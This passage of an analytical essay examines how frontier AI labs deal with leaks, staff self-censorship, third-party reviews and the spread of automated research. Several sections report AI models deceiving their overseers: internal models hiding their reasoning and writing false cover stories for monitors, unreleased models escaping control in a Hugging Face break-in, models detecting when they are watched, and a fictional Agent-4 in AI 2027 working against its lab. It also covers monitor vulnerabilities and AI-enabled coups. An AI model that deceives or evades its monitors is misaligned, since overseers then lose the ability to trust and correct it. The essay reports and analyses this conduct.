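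Labs can also look for leakers after a leak. When a news story reveals internal information, OpenAI's security team reportedly gives the text to a special version of ChatGPT with access to company documents, Slack messages and email. The system finds files or channels that contain the same information and lists who could see them. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* adds that it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

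A tool like this could affect people who never leak. If 40 employees had access to an alarming safety report and one of them gave it to a journalist, all 40 would become suspects. An employee who knows this might avoid joining a channel where colleagues discuss safety problems, or might raise her own doubts only in conversation. She may also trust the company's anonymous reporting system less, even if the security team never searches it.

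### Hiring and written records

A lab might try to prevent dissent by hiring fewer people who are likely to object. OpenAI's closer vetting and the questions about loyalty that Aschenbrenner described would fit such a policy, but neither shows that a lab has rejected anyone for strong views on safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, estimated in August 2024 that nearly half of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety there had left, but the estimate he gave Fortune covers departures, not hiring. Labs continue to recruit safety researchers, including some who left a rival in protest, like Jan Leike.

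Rejecting worried candidates would be wasteful even from the lab's point of view. If one in ten of them would leak something, the lab would reject nine people who wouldn't for every leaker it avoided. Many of the nine would be good at finding dangers, since people tend to look harder for problems they take seriously.

Rivals would also have less reason to trust the lab. If careful hiring cut each employee's chance of reporting a breach from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, the chance that at least one of 200 insiders would report it would fall from 87 to 33 per cent. For a rival that knew about the hiring policy, the staff's silence would then be much weaker evidence that no breach had occurred.

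There is better evidence that fear of exposure makes people write less down. In August 2024 the judge in a US antitrust case against Google wrote that he was "taken aback" by its efforts to avoid leaving a paper trail. For years Google had set many internal chats to delete themselves after 24 hours and had trained employees to be careful about what they wrote. It was worried about lawsuits and regulators, but an employee with a grudge can also use a frank email against a company. Dissenters take similar precautions, as Sutskever did with his disappearing email.

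This probably harms safety work by keeping later colleagues from finding out why a team rejected a safeguard or ignored a warning. Outside reviewers have the same problem and have to rely more on interviews. No public study has measured this effect at a frontier lab.

### What employees tell reviewers

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines reviews in which a lab invites an outside firm to check whether it follows its own safety framework, and identifies self-censorship as one of their main weaknesses. Employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or want to protect their pay. A group can also develop a code of silence, especially when everyone shares in the rewards, as when a successful launch raises the value of a lab's shares.

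Employees may also keep quiet because they worry that talking to a reviewer would breach a confidentiality agreement. Managers and lawyers may not want staff to be too frank, because a review showing that a company knew about a danger and did little about it could help someone prove negligence in court.

A small drop in candour can make a reviewer's report much less useful. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a lab is breaking its framework, and the reviewer will interview five people who would know. If each independently has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning a breach, the reviewer has an 83 per cent chance of hearing about it, and a clean report lowers the rival's estimate from 20 to 4 per cent. If fear cuts each person's chance of mentioning it to 5 per cent, the reviewer has only a 23 per cent chance of hearing about it, and a clean report lowers the estimate only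 to 16 per cent. A rival that doesn't know how frightened the staff are can't tell which estimate to use.

These probabilities are invented, and the research that Homewood and colleagues cite on self-censorship mostly comes from auditing and other fields. But some of it suggests that employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers, perhaps because a reviewer seems more likely to act. Interviews with staff can therefore still be very useful if the lab makes it safe to answer.

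To make it safer for employees to speak up, Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys, private interviews, protection for whistleblowers and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements allow. They also suggest bonuses for compliance, but these could backfire if they depend on what the reviewer finds, because everyone would have a financial reason to keep quiet about a breach. Rewarding people for reporting problems early would avoid this.

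Self-censorship at one lab matters to its rivals partly because some labs base their standards on what others do. Homewood and colleagues note that Meta and OpenAI define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already released. If employees at a careless lab are too afraid to speak up, rivals may assume its choices are safe and copy them.

### Criticism from inside the lab

Supporters of openness argue that a lab can earn trust by letting its staff criticise it, because a lab with something to hide would lose too much by doing so. Suppose a lab gains 10 units from its rivals' trust. A lab that keeps its promises loses 3 units by tolerating criticism, mostly through embarrassment, while a lab that secretly breaks them loses 15, because someone would reveal the breach. Only the honest lab gains overall from tolerance, so rivals can treat tolerance as evidence of honesty.

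The argument fails if a dishonest lab can let employees voice opinions but forbid them to show evidence. The harm it suffers from tolerating critics might then fall to 5 units, and it would tolerate them as readily as the honest lab. Freedom to criticise is therefore a better sign of honesty when employees can also take documents to a regulator or an embedded evaluator.

Several people have criticised their lab and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger did so at Anthropic when he publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon about the danger. In October 2025 Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly objected when the company subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticised it, writing that he was speaking at "possibly a risk to my whole career". He stayed, but in February 2026 OpenAI disbanded his small team and made him its chief futurist. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that was a promotion,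 a way to sideline him or an ordinary reorganisation. Platformer had described a pattern at large technology companies in which staff speak out and the company then eliminates their team in a reorganisation.

These cases show that labs tolerate some criticism from some people. By October 2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) was describing elite researchers who led a rebellion at their own companies. Such people have unusual bargaining power, and a junior engineer on a work visa can't assume she would be treated the same way.

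Cases where tolerating dissent made a rival more willing to cooperate are also hard to find. Three competitors backed Dario Amodei's call for pacing a few days after Hubinger's post, but none cited Anthropic's treatment of its critics as a reason. The argument for openness is plausible, but so far it rests more on reasoning than on evidence.

### Criticism of xAI by rival researchers

Employees can also criticise a competitor, which is much less risky for them. In July 2025 Elon Musk's lab, xAI, released Grok 4 without the safety report that labs usually publish with a major model. The day before, an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless". An adviser to xAI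 replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but it had not published the results.

Barak wrote that he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor. Readers also had reason to be wary, since criticism of xAI could help OpenAI and Anthropic. But anyone could check the main complaint, that xAI had not published a safety report, without trusting the critics' motives. Marks also admitted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own release practices. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report that April.

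In August, about six weeks after the launch, xAI published a new safety framework and a report on Grok 4. The criticism may have sped up their publication, but xAI was already under pressure because it had promised a framework and missed its own deadline. One episode isn't enough to show that public criticism between labs raises standards.

It could also make labs less willing to share. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation against OpenAI. A person close to DeepMind replied that the company does not suppress such findings and routinely publishes them after warning those affected. For a technical flaw, warning the other lab privately before publishing seems better, because the lab can fix the flaw before attackers learn of it. Criticism of a missing safety report needs no such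 delay, because nobody can exploit the omission. But outsiders only noticed that xAI's report was missing because Grok 4 was on sale. If a lab keeps a model for its own use, its rivals' researchers may not know there is anything to criticise.

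## Internal models and automated research: fewer people able to object

Only a lab's staff and outsiders it invites in can see what its unreleased models do. An employee who sees something alarming can threaten to stop work, but the threat worries her managers only if they need her. By late 2026, AI was doing more of the research at frontier labs, and the labs had models much stronger than any they had released. Both changes tend to weaken employees' leverage.

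### How much of the research AI does

In June 2026 Claude was writing 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, according to TNW's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That figure overstates how little the lab needs people, because someone may still have decided what the code should do and whether it worked. A figure from September is more useful. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that people still led most of the research and development. Both figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude, and the second depends on what the company counts as leading.

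The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, its staff choose the research priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a model.

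The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

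Taken at face value, those estimates mean that without AI's help Anthropic's pace would fall from 2 times the old rate to 1.2 times, so AI would account for about 40 per cent of current progress. People account for more than the remaining 60 per cent, because much of the AI's work would stop if nobody directed it. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

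While people still direct the research, automation may make a walkout more damaging to the lab. If everyone directing the work stopped for three months, a lab moving at twice its old pace would lose what used to be six months of progress. But their bargaining power would fall quickly once AI could direct the work too. Employees who stay at a lab in order to press for a pause later may therefore wait until the lab no longer needs them.

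Better measurements would show how close that point is. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking how researchers spend their time and the share of a lab's research budget spent on capital, such as chips, instead of people. A rising capital share could mean that staff matter less, or just that chips have become more expensive.

### When a project needs fewer willing people

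In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seized power have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the government. Those people could stop a coup by refusing. In August 1991, for example, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group could seize power without their cooperation.

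The paper is about seizing a state, but its reasoning also applies to a lab whose leaders want to train a model that most of their researchers think is too dangerous. Suppose *N* people could do the work and the lab needs *m* of them. The project stops only if more than *N* − *m* people refuse.

| Situation | People able to do the work | People needed | Refusals that stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little automation | 1,000 | 300 | 701 (70%) |
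| Much automation | 1,000 | 50 | 951 (95%) |
| Almost full automation | 1,000 | 5 | 996 (over 99%) |
| A few irreplaceable specialists | 6 | 5 | 2 (33%) |

The numbers are invented. In the first row, the lab would have to give up if three-quarters of its researchers refused. In the second, it could go ahead with the quarter who were willing and still have 200 people to spare. Managers could also pick the most loyal people for a small team, which they can't do when they need almost everyone.

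The last row shows how automation could instead give a few employees more power. If AI does everything except one task that only six people understand, two of them can halt the project. Their power might not last long, because the lab could pay all six people enormous sums, train others or have AI learn the task. They might also be less inclined to object than the average researcher, especially if the lab chose them for their loyalty.

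Large projects may never have been very vulnerable to staff refusing to work on them. Almost nobody left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds, and the Soviet Biopreparat program developed biological weapons even though it relied on a large staff. Needing many people restrains leaders only if those people understand what they are working on, object to it and are in a position to refuse. Researchers at frontier labs meet those conditions better than Soviet weapons scientists did, so they have more influence to lose.

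Employees don't always use their power to make a lab more cautious. In November 2023 OpenAI's board had to take Sam Altman back because the company could not function without the employees who threatened to leave. In a highly automated lab, the directors could have let them leave. Automation therefore shifts power from employees to whoever controls the AI systems and the computers they run on. That could be a reckless chief executive or a board trying to dismiss one.

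Davidson and his co-authors suggest that AI systems could supply some of the lost resistance if developers trained them to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power. A lab could similarly train its research agents to refuse to hide a failed safety test. But the people who train an AI system decide what it will refuse, and they could train a different version for internal use, so outsiders would have to check the version the lab uses internally.

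### Models that stay inside the lab

Customers, academics and rival researchers all test a released model. Fewer people see a lab's internal models, and the lab can reduce that number further by restricting access. If agents let five people do work that once took fifty, the other forty-five never learn of problems they might have reported. Under the detection formula, cutting the number of people who know of a breach from 200 to 20 makes disclosure much less likely, even if nobody becomes more afraid to speak.

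The agents produce more records of their work than people can read, so labs use software to pick out what looks suspicious. An engineer who might once have noticed a strange result while doing the work now sees it only if the software flags it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood in July. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected the system in use.

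If a model behaves well only during tests, people watching it directly may also miss behavior they would otherwise report. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, warned in September that models are increasingly able to detect when someone is watching them, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to report to the state on catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but the reports are summaries of the companies' own assessments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Those figures would help, but a count of the employees who can use and inspect the strongest unreleased model would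 more directly measure how many people could raise an alarm.

Rivals would also find it hard to interpret a lab's decision to stop releasing models. The lab may have stopped developing them, or it may be using its best model to build the next one faster.

### The Axios report of 24 November 2026

Some insiders did speak to a reporter that November. The Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the labs could safely release their strongest internal models. They described these models as far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

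According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher said that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Several employees thought executives were out of touch with the danger, and some feared they would put profit first.

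The report relies on what people said, without internal documents or test results. It does not specify which models escaped control, how often this happened, or what share of employees "many" refers to. Some of the sources worked outside the two companies. Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 16,000 staff on LinkedIn in July, so even if all two dozen sources had been employees, they would have made up less than 0.2 per cent of staff. That is the wrong comparison if only a few hundred people have seen the models, but outsiders don't know how many have.

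Public events support some of the claims. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the company clearly had an extraordinarily capable model that the public could not use. Unreleased models also carried out the break-in at Hugging Face, which shows that a lab can lose control of one during a test. The claim about cover stories depends much more on the sources' word. There are too many sources for one person's grudge to explain the whole report, but colleagues who attend the same meetings can share a mistake.

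In the replies that Mills quotes, neither company denied the article's central claim. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. This was probably the delay that Dario Amodei announced six days later, in which case the article can't have caused it. The article also didn't prompt OpenAI's idea of limiting capabilities, because it quotes Altman already praising his chief scientist's proposal for such limits.

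Leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI could read in the report that researchers at both companies had the same fears, which might make each company more confident that the other would accept a slowdown. But they also read that their closest competitor had a far stronger model in reserve, which is a reason to hurry. Test results would have made the danger harder to dismiss, but they might also have revealed how the models worked. The sources could have given more detail to METR, whose staff had the access to check it.

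### The leak in "AI 2027"

Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, has written about a leak much later in the automation of research. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario he published with Scott Alexander and three others, follows a fictional American lab called OpenBrain. Very few people know what its best internal models can do. By mid-2027, most of its human researchers can no longer contribute anything useful, though the best of them still help with planning and judgment.

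In September 2027 the lab has a model, Agent-4, that makes its algorithmic progress about fifty times faster. The safety team finds evidence that Agent-4 is deceiving the company and working against it. A whistleblower leaks a memo about this to *The New York Times*, which publishes the story in October. The public is furious, and the government joins the company's leaders on a committee to oversee the project. The committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese competitor is only about two months behind. In one of the scenario's two endings, the committee carries on and humanity eventually loses control. In the other, it slows down and the lab builds safer models.

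This is a forecast in the form of a story, so it isn't evidence that a leak would happen this way. Its most useful point is that a frightened employee's hesitation could do far more damage after research is automated than before. At fifty times the normal rate, a month's delay in reporting a danger allows about four years of ordinary algorithmic progress. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, the same delay allows two months of progress.

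In the story, the leak takes the decision away from the company. It doesn't determine what the new committee will do, because the race with China puts pressure on officials as well as executives. By then the researchers also have little power to strike, so they can influence the decision only through what they know.

The real disclosures of November 2026 came at an earlier stage, when people still led most of the research. The whistleblower in the story has a document that outsiders can examine, while Mills's readers had only anonymous accounts. An early warning leaves more time to act but is easier to dismiss. Employees who wait for evidence as strong as the fictional memo may get it only when they have little time left to use it.

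### Outside assessors as witnesses

Outside assessors could fill some of the gap left by employees who no longer see the work. METR's staff can ask about projects they don't work on, and they can look at several companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might operate outside the companies' control.

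METR's work at Anthropic shows what such a witness can add. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. An unpublished version was less certain, giving a central estimate just below 2 but adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor", as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It said publicly that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", whereas an employee who revealed the same figures could have lost her job.

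METR also disagreed with Anthropic on a more important point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A rival trying to judge Anthropic's restraint would learn more from this assessment than from another anonymous warning.

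But readers have to take much of METR's judgment on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and helping them would defeat the purpose of pacing. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed this, but the public doesn't know what the check would have found. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

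There were also few assessors, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. They can act as witnesses but can't replace employees' bargaining power, because Anthropic doesn't need METR's staff to train its next model.
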